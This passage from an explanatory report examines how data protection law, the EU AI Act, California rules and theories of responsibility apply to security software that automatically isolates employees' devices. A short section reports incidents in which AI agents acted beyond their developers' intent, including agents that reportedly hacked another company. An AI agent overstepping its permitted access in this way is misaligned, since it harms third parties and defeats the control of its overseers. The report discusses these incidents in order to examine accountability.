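A firm that relies on legal authorisation has to point to a law that permits the automated decision and sets out suitable safeguards for the people affected. According to Recital 71 of the GDPR, laws may authorise such decisions "to ensure the security and reliability of a service provided by the controller" (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data), but a recital can't authorise anything by itself.

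The GDPR's general duty to keep data secure does not specifically authorise automated blocking or set safeguards for the people blocked. The EU rules for digital providers described earlier do call for automated monitoring, but monitoring is different from cutting off someone's access, and the rules contain no procedure for a wrongly isolated employee to object. An operator under those rules could argue that a duty to respond to incidents implies permission to contain them, but that reading is untested. Legislators could fix this by expressly authorising short automatic containment and requiring prompt review.

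Even when the contract or consent exception applies, the operator must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 sets no deadline for any of these, so a person blocked at 3 a.m. may have to wait for human intervention unless the firm has someone on duty. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special categories of data, such as health or religion. A behaviour-analytics product that picked up signs of an employee's illness could trigger them.

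An operator that can't rely on any exception can still comply by having a person make a real decision before the isolation, or by keeping the automatic step too mild and too short to affect anyone significantly. A login challenge, a block on mass copying or an isolation that expires after 30 minutes would all help limit the effect. The law gives operators a reason to choose the responses that do least harm to people wrongly flagged, even though it has no provisions on detectors.

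### The right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives a person the right to know that an automated decision exists, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. For years, academics disagreed about whether this meant a general description of the software or an explanation of the individual decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal leaned towards an explanation of the individual decision. Metikoš reports that Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors they took into account and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision.

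In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from their data. A complex formula wouldn't be enough, because few people could understand it. An explanation of how far different data would have changed the outcome might be sufficient.

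That is a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the accountant that the detector wouldn't have flagged the same login in the afternoon. It is short, she can check it against what she did, and it doesn't disclose the whole model. The words "actually applied" also mean that the firm hasn't met the court's requirement if its explanation method gives her a plausible reason that the detector didn't use. Such methods often disagree about the same detector, so an operator should test its explanations before sending them to anyone.

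Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrets. The court ruled that a company can't refuse to explain a decision simply by saying that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. National law can't automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is involved.

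Uber had already argued, as BDK Advokati recounts, that explaining its anti-fraud processes would help people get round them and benefit its competitors. The Court of Appeal said Uber hadn't shown why it needed to withhold everything. A firm that fears helping intruders can make a stronger case, because its clients' data is at stake and those clients have rights too. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerned trade secrets and other people's personal data, not the risk of evasion, but the same procedure would work here. The firm could show the threshold and the weights to the regulator and give the accountant a more general reason.

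This right has two large gaps. An organisation normally has a month to answer a request, or up to three months if the request is complex. The accountant could use the answer to clear her record, but not to get back online.

The accountant may also have no right to this kind of explanation if Article 22 doesn't apply to her. The Court of Appeal limited Article 15(1)(h) to solely automated decisions with significant effects. Metikoš criticises this reading because software can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally takes. He points out that the Austrian data protection authority ordered an explanation in 2020 without finding that the decision was solely automated. Under the court's reading, an employer that adds a real but brief human check improves the decision but no longer has to explain the software's part in it. The accountant could still request a copy of her personal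 data, including the recorded login and probably her score, but the copy might not show what produced the score.

PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention in an automated decision. An operator could tell blocked users about this right in the message that announces the block.

### Proposed changes in the EU

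In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus" that would amend several EU laws, including the GDPR. It would rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

The Commission's explanation, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), adds that an organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. The accountant's firm would no longer have to show that an analyst couldn't have handled the flag, but it might have to explain why its software isolated her laptop instead of sending a prompt. The firm could answer that a prompt is less effective because it stops fewer thieves.

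The Council's presidency reportedly dropped the change to Article 22 from its compromise in early 2026. *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026), by EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the package, reports that a group of member states led by Germany and Poland blocked a compromise on it at the end of June. The European Parliament was still preparing its own position in July. The AI part of the package has become law separately, but it didn't amend Article 22, so operators should plan for the current text.

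PPC Land suggests that the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under the Commission's proposal. That is probably true of the ban itself, but Uber would still have had to inform its drivers and let them contest the blocks, so it might have been fined anyway.

### The United Kingdom's reform

The United Kingdom has already made a larger change through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now rely on most legal grounds, including their legitimate interests, to take solely automated decisions with significant effects. As safeguards, they must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A restriction close to the old ban still applies to decisions based on special categories of data.

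The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the lesson from Uber's risk team still applies, but failing that test has a different consequence. Some of the drivers who sued in Amsterdam worked in the United Kingdom, where the new rules would allow a company in Uber's position to let software deactivate drivers, provided it told them and gave them a real way to object.

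The Act gives British organisations a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, including detecting and preventing crime, that they don't have to weigh against the person's interests. They can't rely on these for a solely automated decision with significant effects. The Act separately names network security as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest, which does require weighing. A firm that wants its software to isolate laptops overnight should therefore rely on network security and do the weighing, even though crime prevention involves less paperwork.

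If the accountant worked for a British firm, the isolation itself would probably be lawful even if it affected her significantly. Her complaint would be that the firm didn't tell her what it had done or give her anyone to call. The Act doesn't say how quickly human intervention must follow, but a firm that lets software act within seconds will find it hard to argue that six hours is a reasonable time to wait for a person to step in.

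## How AI laws treat security tools

Data protection law puts most of its duties on the accountant's firm, which can't inspect how the detector it bought works. The EU's AI Act also regulates the vendor. If the Act classes an AI system as high-risk, the vendor must test and document it before selling it. Most intrusion detectors fall outside that class, including many that block people's access without human approval.

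### What the high-risk class requires

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that EU law requires an outside body to assess, such as certain medical devices. Or its intended use may appear in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas, including critical infrastructure and employment.

The Act calls the vendor a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". Four of their duties matter most to a flagged person:

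- Data governance: the vendor must train and test the system on data that represent the people and setting it is meant for, and must look for biases.
- Logging: the system must record events automatically, and the operator must keep the logs it controls for at least six months.
- Human oversight: the vendor must design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias and override it. The operator must assign this job to people with the training and authority to do it.
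- Accuracy: the system must be appropriately accurate for its purpose, and the vendor must state its accuracy in the instructions.

The accountant would benefit from all of these. Her firm could check the software's stated accuracy before letting it isolate laptops. It would also have to give someone the authority to reverse an isolation, although the Act doesn't expressly require that person to be on duty at 3 a.m.

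An employer must also tell its staff before using a high-risk system at work. If an operator relies on an Annex III system for a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can usually ask what part the system played. Unlike the GDPR right to an explanation, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal read it, this right applies even when a human made the final decision. The right to ask doesn't cover systems in the critical infrastructure category.

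Outside the high-risk class, the Act requires very little of a detector's vendor or operator. They must take measures to support "AI literacy" among the people who run it, including outside contractors. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 weakened this duty in July 2026 and doesn't require anyone to guarantee a particular level of knowledge. Manually written signature rules generally don't count as AI.

### Why most detectors fall outside it

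Annex III of the Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Under recital 55, a component intended solely for cybersecurity isn't a safety component. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give four examples of such cybersecurity components, including software that supports the detection of unauthorised access and a honeypot (a decoy that attracts intruders) that neutralises threats in real time. A security tool therefore doesn't become high-risk merely because it acts without waiting for a person.

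The Commission reasons that a safety component directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, as a water-pressure sensor does. The draft also excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, a description that fits most intrusion detectors.

The category covers only organisations that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the accountant's firm would almost certainly be outside it anyway. A hospital would be too, because healthcare isn't one of the listed kinds of infrastructure. Software that wrongly isolated a hospital's medication server still wouldn't be high-risk under this heading, even if a patient died as a result.

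Regulation 2026/1744 also changed the definition of a safety component. A component qualifies if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunction endangers the health and safety of people or property. Under the new wording, a component fulfils a safety function only if it is intended to prevent or mitigate such risks. Recital 7 of the regulation excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as convenience, automation or better performance, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity. The exclusion of detectors therefore still depends on recital 55, which isn't binding by itself.

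The part of the definition about malfunctions is open to dispute. Wrongly isolating the computer that controls a power company's turbine could endanger people regardless of the detector's purpose, so a court that read the definition literally might call the detector a safety component. Recital 55 and the draft guidelines make this unlikely, since the guidelines recognise only components that perform a safety function.

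### When a detector can also stop a machine

Recital 55 excludes only components used "solely" for cybersecurity. Suppose a water company buys software that learns how its pumps normally behave, alerts the security team to strange commands, and shuts the pumps down when the pressure becomes dangerous. The draft lists triggering a "safe stop" in dangerous conditions as a safety function, so the software would be high-risk if the water company has critical status.

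The vendor couldn't avoid this by selling the alarm and the safe stop as linked modules. The draft treats components, including coordinating AI agents, as a single system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. A security module can stay outside the class if it is separable and contributes nothing to the safe stop.

The draft's examples for electricity grids show how fine the distinctions can be.

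| What the software does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Monitors the grid's communication network and alerts security staff to possible intrusions | No |
| Finds anomalies in operating data to support decisions on critical functions, such as shutdowns | Yes |
| Finds anomalies in operating data for a human operator to check | No |
| Guards the site's perimeter with cameras, radar or drones | Yes |

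Under the draft, anomaly detection is high-risk when it supports a decision to shut down the grid, but not when an operator checks the anomalies before deciding what to do. The draft says that the second kind lacks a direct safety function. But it also says that human involvement has no effect on whether a listed use is high-risk, which makes the distinction hard to understand.

The rules for detecting intruders are also odd. A camera system that spots someone climbing a plant's fence is high-risk, but software that spots someone breaking into the plant's network is not, even though the network intruder may be able to do more damage.

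### When the software watches employees

The employment category matters more to the accountant. Annex III includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, but the draft treats either one as enough if it is systematic. "Behaviour" includes whether someone is likely to follow workplace rules, and the draft gives "employee risk profiling" as an example. But it exempts systems that an employer uses "purely and exclusively" to protect property and company assets, and systems used only to meet an outside legal obligation. The second exemption might cover monitoring that the NIS2 Directive requires.

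Behaviour analytics can fit both descriptions. An insider-risk score estimates how likely an employee is to break the rules, and its purpose may be to protect client files. The draft doesn't directly address this overlap, but the word "exclusively" suggests that the exemption depends on what else the employer does with the results. If the detector flags the accountant's login and the firm isolates her laptop, the system is probably exempt. It loses the exemption if her manager also uses the login times to judge how hard she works.

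Tools that warn only the employee are easier to exempt. The draft gives the example of software that stops people from sending information to the wrong recipient, as long as it doesn't report them to anyone else at the company and isn't designed to pressure them to produce more. A firm could use such a tool to prevent some leaks without building a record of its employees' mistakes.

### When a risk score reaches a disciplinary file

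Suppose the accountant often works late from hotels, her insider-risk score rises, and her manager puts the score in a disciplinary file. The firm is now using the score to evaluate her behaviour, so it can no longer say that it uses the system only to protect assets. This is true even if the manager makes the final decision, because the draft also covers decisions in which a person relies significantly on the system's output.

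The Act has a separate exemption for minor tasks, such as preparing documents for someone else to assess. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, for example by scoring an employee's reliability.

Who has to comply depends on the purpose for which the vendor sold the software. If the vendor advertises the score for disciplinary cases, the product is high-risk from the start. If the vendor offers it only for security, the firm changes its purpose by using the score in those cases. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that an organisation that repurposes someone else's AI system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations.

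An accounting firm would then have to document the accuracy and training data of software it didn't build. The vendor normally has to help, but not if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses when it sold the product. Most employers would find it much easier to keep the score out of the file.

It is less clear whether using the score once would make the system high-risk. The draft refers to systematic monitoring or evaluation, so an employer could argue that citing one score in one case doesn't change the system's purpose.

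The employer may not need the score. A log showing that someone copied 4,000 client files at midnight is evidence of what happened, and the employee can dispute or explain it. A score of 84 is only the software's estimate, and it adds little if the log already supports the case. If the log doesn't support the case, discipline based on the score would be hard to justify.

### What applies now

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management. Vendors therefore still have little official guidance on how accurate a system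 needs to be.

If a vendor lawfully sells one unit of a product before the new date, it can keep selling that product without meeting the new requirements unless it significantly changes the design. Recital 39 of the regulation does not specify whether retraining a detector on new data counts as a significant change, so it is unclear how long an insider-risk product already on the market could stay exempt.

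The guidelines aren't final either. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, they were due in February 2026, and the Commission's missing that deadline helped speed up the postponement of the duties. The Commission published the draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

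No final version seems to have appeared by late November. Uuk (2026) reported then in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was seeking comments on a draft of another document, a template that certain operators will have to use to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights.

Even the final guidelines won't be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach. A vendor can reasonably assume that an ordinary detector isn't high-risk, but should be more careful about relying on the draft's treatment of insider-risk scores.

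### California's conditional exemption

In California, it matters much more whether a person really made the decision. The state's rules on "automated decisionmaking technology" apply to technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

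The definition excludes firewalls, anti-virus and anti-malware software only if they "do not replace human decision making", according to National Law Review. The exemption therefore adds almost nothing, since a tool that met this condition wouldn't fall under the definition anyway. Ordinary databases and spreadsheets are exempt on the same condition, and an earlier draft gave the example of using a spreadsheet to decide who gets promoted.

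Software that isolates the accountant's laptop without anyone's approval replaces a human decision, so being a security tool wouldn't exempt it from the rules. But the rules cover only "significant decisions". Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* lists decisions that provide or deny financial services, housing, education, healthcare, or opportunities and pay for employees and contractors. Isolating her laptop for one night probably doesn't count. Automatically suspending a freelance bookkeeper's account might, if the bookkeeper loses paid work as a result.

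Human involvement counts in California only if the reviewer can interpret the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. If a manager meets these conditions before disciplining someone with a high insider-risk score, the California rules don't apply. In the EU, the system could still be high-risk however careful the manager was.

California first proposed rules closer to the EU's. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) also covered technology that executes a decision or substantially facilitates a human's decision, which could have included the score.

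Where the final rules apply, people can find out how a business used the technology in a significant decision about them, and in some cases they can opt out. A right to opt out makes little sense for intrusion detection, because a thief using a stolen account could opt out in the owner's name.

### Whether security tools should be exempt

Attackers keep changing their methods, and a vendor may need to update its detector within hours of discovering an attack. If a major update required a fresh assessment, customers would be exposed to the attack until the vendor completed it. Strict rules for AI could also push vendors back towards hand-written signatures, such as the one that mistook sales of a folding table for attacks on a database. Most flags do little harm, and few people would want the law to treat every spam filter as high-risk. People who are flagged also keep their rights under data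 protection and discrimination law, even if the AI Act exempts the detector.

The argument about speed is weaker than it seems. For most Annex III uses, vendors assess their own systems without an outside body. If a system keeps learning after release, the vendor can also specify certain changes in advance so that they don't trigger a new assessment.

Other laws don't fully close the gap the exemption leaves, because they mostly bind the operator. An accounting firm can't retrain its detector on more representative data or measure its errors across thousands of customers, but the vendor can. Vendors publish little of this information voluntarily. Microsoft, for instance, gives only one overall precision figure for its automatic containment.

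Exempting security software from the high-risk class is easiest to defend when the software only raises a flag, because someone can still check the flag before anything happens to the person concerned. When software cuts people off automatically, which is called containment, any harm happens before anyone checks. Legislators could keep the exemption for detection and set a few separate duties for containment. Vendors would have to state the precision of each type of containment and log every use, and operators would have to keep someone available who could reverse it. These duties would barely slow updates to the detector, and a firm would know how often the software isolates the wrong laptop before deciding whether to let it act without human approval.

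## Who is responsible for a wrong or missed response

An accountant who misses a filing deadline because software isolated her laptop will want to know who is responsible. Her firm might say that the software did it, that the vendor built the software, or that an analyst at another company should have been watching. All three answers could be true, because "responsible" has several meanings.

### Four meanings of responsibility

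People often confuse responsibility with liability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. It helps to ask four separate questions:

- Who caused the harm? The software sent the command that cut her connection, but the harm also depended on the threshold, the empty night shift and her own decision to work at 3 a.m. Causing harm isn't always wrong.
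- Who is to blame? Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, define blame by causation and fault, so a person is blameworthy for harm they caused by acting faultily.
- Who has to answer for it? An accountable person must explain and justify what happened to someone who can question them, judge their answers and perhaps impose a sanction.
- Who has to pay? The law may require compensation from someone who did nothing wrong.

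The person to blame for a wrong or missed response can be different from the person who has to answer for it and from whoever pays for the damage. Suppose a technician mistypes the threshold as 8 instead of 80 and the software isolates half the firm's laptops. The technician is to blame, the head of security has to answer to the board, and the firm or its insurer pays. Cooper and colleagues note that someone may be accountable because of their position or their ability to explain, even if they didn't directly cause the harm.

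### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that nobody can fairly be responsible for some of the things learning machines do. The argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so nobody can predict or control its particular acts.
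3. Nobody therefore has enough control over those acts.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for them.

One of Matthias's examples closely resembles the accountant's case. In it, a lift that learns an office building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift had adjusted its own program since leaving the factory, so nobody could have predicted the delay.

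Behaviour analytics software also keeps learning, but it learns only how to calculate the score. Nobody at the accountant's firm decided that her login should score 84. A person did set the software to isolate a laptop at any score above 80, decided that the isolation should last until someone lifted it, and chose which machines to exempt. That person can answer for those choices even though they had never heard of her deadline.

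The firm could also foresee mistakes of this kind. Even software that is right 99% of the time will almost certainly isolate the wrong laptop eventually. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they can't guarantee that a particular machine will work on a particular occasion. That is a good reason not to blame anyone for failing to predict the accountant's case, but it doesn't excuse a firm that knew some employees would lose their connections and arranged no way to restore them.

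Matthias accepts part of this reply. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though Matthias calls this "a different point". In another example, software diagnoses lung cancer. Matthias rejects having an expert check each diagnosis, because the software is meant for places that lack a specialist. The accountant's firm, by contrast, has nobody on duty at 3 a.m. because it chose not to pay for a night shift.

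Sometimes nobody will be to blame. Even if the firm sends a prompt to her phone, limits the isolation to half an hour and keeps an analyst on call, she could still miss a deadline that falls within that half hour. The firm would still owe her an explanation.

### When nobody configured the result

The argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when several products interact. Suppose a detector flags the accountant's login, and a separate identity product forces her to reset her password. The detector then treats a password reset at 3 a.m. as suspicious and raises her score. A language-model agent counts the login, the reset and the higher score as three independent pieces of evidence, so it isolates her laptop and suspends her account. Each product worked within its settings, but nobody decided that a single unusual login should cut her off.

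It may be hard to find anyone who understands the whole sequence of steps that led to a wrong or missed response. Cooper and colleagues point out that developers often build on models that other companies trained, and that many people worked on those models. An agent also chooses its own steps, so there may be no written rule for anyone to defend.

AI agents have already done things their developers didn't intend. Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, discusses incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as well as similar mishaps during testing at Anthropic. He challenges AI companies to propose a realistic framework for holding someone legally accountable for what agents do.

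In the accountant's case, someone connected the products and gave the agent permission to isolate laptops. They could have tested the products together and probably found that the agent was counting the same evidence three times. If they didn't run that test, they are at least partly to blame. But if they tested carefully and the agent still did something nobody could reasonably have expected, blaming them would be unfair. So there can be cases where nobody is to blame, but far fewer than Matthias describes.

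Even when no one is to blame for what an organisation's agents do, the organisation can decide in advance who will be accountable for it. Ghanem regards the responsibility gap as a reason to name an accountable person. Matthias would object that it is unjust to hold people responsible for machines they can't sufficiently control. This is a good objection to punishing them, but they can still fairly be required to investigate what happened, explain it and change the settings.

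### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described "the problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a computer system that it is hard to tell who is to blame when it causes harm. Unlike in a responsibility gap, several people may be at fault, but an outsider can't work out who they are or what each did.

The accountant's isolation involved the vendor's engineers, whoever labelled the training data, the person who set the threshold, the manager who left the night shift empty and the provider that monitored the firm's network. Each can say that their contribution would have been harmless without the others'. Kulothungan (2025) likewise observes in *Securing the AI Frontier* that it can be hard to tell whether the developers, the security team or the organisation should be accountable for a false alarm or a missed attack.

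Nissenbaum also warned that people excuse software errors as inevitable "bugs" and blame the computer as if it were a moral agent. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the "bug" excuse more plausible, because even a good model makes some mistakes. A vendor that promises 99% precision can describe the accountant's case as one of the 1% of alerts expected to be wrong. That may be a fair defence of the detector, but it doesn't explain why the firm took until morning to correct a mistake it expected.

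### The moral crumple zone

When it is unclear who is responsible for an accident, the blame often falls on whoever was closest to it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person takes the blame for technology they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing, but the reactor was losing coolant. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in an important tank, and managers had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters. Early news reports still focused on human error.

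The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, which killed 228 people, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly an aircraft they were used to monitoring. They raised the nose when they should have lowered it. The stall warning stopped when the nose was extremely high and sounded again whenever they began to correct the mistake. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, but not yet on that aircraft.

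In Elish's account, the operators and pilots did make mistakes, but it is a misattribution to treat those mistakes as the whole explanation and overlook the people who designed and managed the systems.

A security analyst with ten seconds to approve a block is in a similar position. If the analyst approves isolating the accountant, the firm can tell her that a person made the decision. If the analyst refuses and the accountant turns out to be a thief, the firm can say that a person overruled the software. The firm may also have added the approval step to avoid the rules on solely automated decisions, although a ten-second check would probably not be enough to avoid them.

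Whether the analyst deserves blame depends on what they could reasonably have done. An analyst who ignored an on-screen note that the accountant was travelling is partly at fault. If the travel calendar wasn't connected to the security software and 50 other flags were waiting, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the job. An article on AIhub adds that people in this position prevent many failures through routine corrections, and that the AI then gets the credit. For example, an analyst who rings ten travellers and cancels ten mistaken isolations may make the software look more accurate than it is.

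Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error that its operators couldn't see. By the time the accidents became widely known, months of investigation had placed the fault with the manufacturer. After a security incident, an organization running an intrusion detection system could likewise examine the evidence before publicly naming an employee as the cause.

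### When nobody stops the attack

An operator can also be responsible for harm by doing too little. In March 2023 an employee of Capita, a British outsourcing company, accidentally downloaded a malicious file. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, security software raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour but took 58 hours to quarantine the device. The intruder gained administrator privileges in just over four hours and later stole data about 6.6 million people.

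The regulator fined Capita £14 million after considering both causation and fault. It found that a response within one hour, or even four, would probably have contained the intruder. Capita often had only one analyst per shift, when three would be typical for a company of its size. It had met its target for fewer than 30% of these alerts in every month since November 2022, and senior managers knew the centre was performing poorly.

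Capita objected that the one-hour target was only an internal aspiration. The regulator compared it with the targets of 16 other monitoring services, which averaged just over an hour, and found it reasonable. The regulator held the company responsible rather than the analyst on duty, who could easily have been blamed for a failure largely outside their control.

Capita's team had no way to isolate a device automatically. The regulator counted Capita's reliance on manual checks among the company's failures, but didn't say that every operator must let software isolate devices. A well-staffed team that responds within minutes might protect people just as well.

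Some operators have software that can block attacks but leave blocking turned off. In a 2021 attack on Ireland's public health service, the HSE, antivirus software detected the intruder in late March but didn't block the malicious commands because it was set only to monitor (BLG, 2022). The attackers released ransomware on 14 May. One independent hospital and the Department of Health acted on alerts and stopped it from running on their systems.

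If an attack spreads after an operator has switched off autonomous response, an investigator would need to show two things before blaming the operator: that autonomous response would probably have stopped the attack, and that switching it off was unreasonable given what the operator knew at the time. A hospital has a good reason to exempt its medication server from autonomous response, but monitoring-only mode is hard to defend anywhere if nobody acts on the alerts.

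An operator might switch off automatic isolation after a series of mistakes and hire night analysts instead. If an intruder still got through, the operator would have to explain its decision but might not be to blame. An operator that never looked at the setting would have a much weaker defence, because its duty to protect other people's data includes deciding how to respond to an intruder.

### Named owners

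Holding anyone to account for a decision is difficult if nobody knows whose decision it was. A presentation from the US health department (HHS) notes, among the lessons of the Irish attack, that the HSE had no single senior person responsible for cybersecurity and no committee dedicated to overseeing it.

Ghanem separates three roles that people often confuse. Ghanem uses "operator" to mean an individual worker who carries out or approves single actions. A supervisor monitors automatic actions and can stop them. An accountable owner decides what the software may do, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. Ghanem would make the owner independent of the team that runs the models and record the name of whoever approved each extension of the software's powers.

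For the accountant's firm, this means naming an owner for each response rule, such as the rule that isolates a laptop when a login scores above 80. The owner should be able to explain why the threshold is 80 and why the isolation has no time limit, and must have the authority to change both. If the owner asked for a night analyst and the finance director refused, the finance director should answer for that decision. Otherwise, the owner becomes another moral crumple zone, blamed for something they could not control.

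Naming one owner per product wouldn't be enough when products interact, because each owner could truthfully say their own product worked correctly. The firm also needs one person to answer for everything that can cut an employee off.

### What records can establish

The Capita investigation shows why an operator needs good records. Capita told the regulator that its software had stopped the malicious process immediately, but it hadn't said so in its earlier answers, and the incident log didn't make this clear. The regulator also couldn't establish whether anyone had checked the rest of the network after quarantining the first device.

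Different records would answer different questions about the accountant's laptop.

| Record | What an investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether an update by the vendor or a change by the firm affected the result |
| Inputs, including what the detector had learned about her habits | Whether the facts were correct and what the detector treated as normal for her |
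| Score and threshold | Whether the login crossed the line that the owner had approved |
| Action, its start and end times, and who or what ordered it | Whether the software stayed within its permissions and how long she was cut off |
| What the analyst saw and how long the review took | Whether a person really made a decision |
| The owner's reasons for the rule | Whether anyone considered night workers or a milder response |

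The first four would help an investigator work out what caused the isolation. The last two matter more for assigning blame, because an investigator can't tell from a score of 84 and a threshold of 80 whether 80 was a reasonable choice. The times also help in judging what a faster response would have prevented. The regulator could link Capita's delay to the theft partly because it knew the intruder had needed about four hours to gain administrator privileges.

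Agents and interacting products need more detailed records. A language model may give a different answer when someone runs it again, so the firm has to save the agent's original output, searches and commands. The products also need synchronised clocks and a shared incident number. Without these, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the password reset caused the higher score or followed it.

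After a mistake, the rule's owner should review the records and decide whether to change the rule. Elish cites Jerome Lederer, an aviation safety expert who wanted investigators to replace the label "pilot error" with more specific ones, such as error caused by the aircraft's design. A security team could likewise distinguish an analyst's carelessness from a mistake caused by missing information or an impossible workload. The firm can warn a careless analyst, but if the screen didn't show the travel calendar, a warning won't prevent the same mistake with the next traveller.

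### The board's duties under NIS2

The EU's NIS2 Directive makes directors answer for some of these choices. Article 20, in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, requires member states to ensure that the management bodies of essential and important organisations approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures and oversee how it carries them out. Member states must also ensure that these bodies can be held liable if the organisation breaches its security duties under Article 21. Members of management bodies must have training, which should enable them to identify and assess cybersecurity risks (DLA Piper, 2025).

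A board covered by the directive therefore can't leave everything to its security team or a vendor. It should know whether software can cut people off without approval, who can reverse that at night and how often the software makes mistakes, though it doesn't have to choose each threshold. If the board keeps autonomous response switched off, it should also know who will respond instead. Minutes that record these questions and the answers would help an investigator tell whether the board oversaw the system or only signed off on it. National law determines how directors can be held liable, and the directive doesn't change special rules for public institutions and officials.

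Article 20 is more useful after a missed attack than after a mistaken isolation, because the duties behind it concern security. But Article 21 requires proportionate measures and covers business continuity, so a regulator could question a board whose software repeatedly shut down the organisation's own services. A regulator would probably not look into one accountant's lost night, and her firm is likely to fall outside the directive anyway. The firm can still answer to her by telling her who owns the rule that isolated her laptop and when that person will explain what happened.

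## Who pays: contracts, negligence, product liability and immunity

An explanation from the rule's owner doesn't compensate anyone for their losses. Suppose the accountant's client pays a 2,000-euro penalty for filing late and then moves to another firm, which costs the accountant's employer 6,000 euros in profit. The client will probably claim the penalty from her employer, which had promised to file on time, and her employer may try to recover all 8,000 euros from the vendor. The accountant has lost a night's work and has no contract with the vendor.

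Detectors can also harm companies that no one suspected of intrusion. If security software labels a legitimate program malicious, the program's maker may lose sales on every computer that blocks it.

### What the vendor's contract covers

The licence for a detector usually determines how much of the operator's loss the vendor will bear. In a typical licence, the vendor promises that the product will work roughly as its documentation describes, but not that it will be free of errors. The licence excludes liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and caps any other liability at the fees the operator pays over a fixed period, often a year.

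CrowdStrike typically warrants that its cloud services will meet the general industry standards that reasonably apply and will largely work as its help pages describe, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in its March 2026 annual report. A detector could meet both conditions and still isolate the wrong laptop. Customers of one CrowdStrike service also get a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a security breach. The note describes no equivalent for customers when the software locks out their own employees.

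Suppose the accountant's firm pays 4,000 euros a year for its detector, under a licence that excludes lost profits and caps liability at one year's fees. The firm can't claim the 6,000 euros it lost when the client left, and it could claim the 2,000 euros it repaid the client only if the vendor broke a promise. The vendor probably didn't break one if the detector scored the login as designed and the firm itself chose to isolate laptops at that score.

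The firm may have a better claim against the company that monitors its network at night. If that company promised to review every isolation within an hour, the records will show whether it did.

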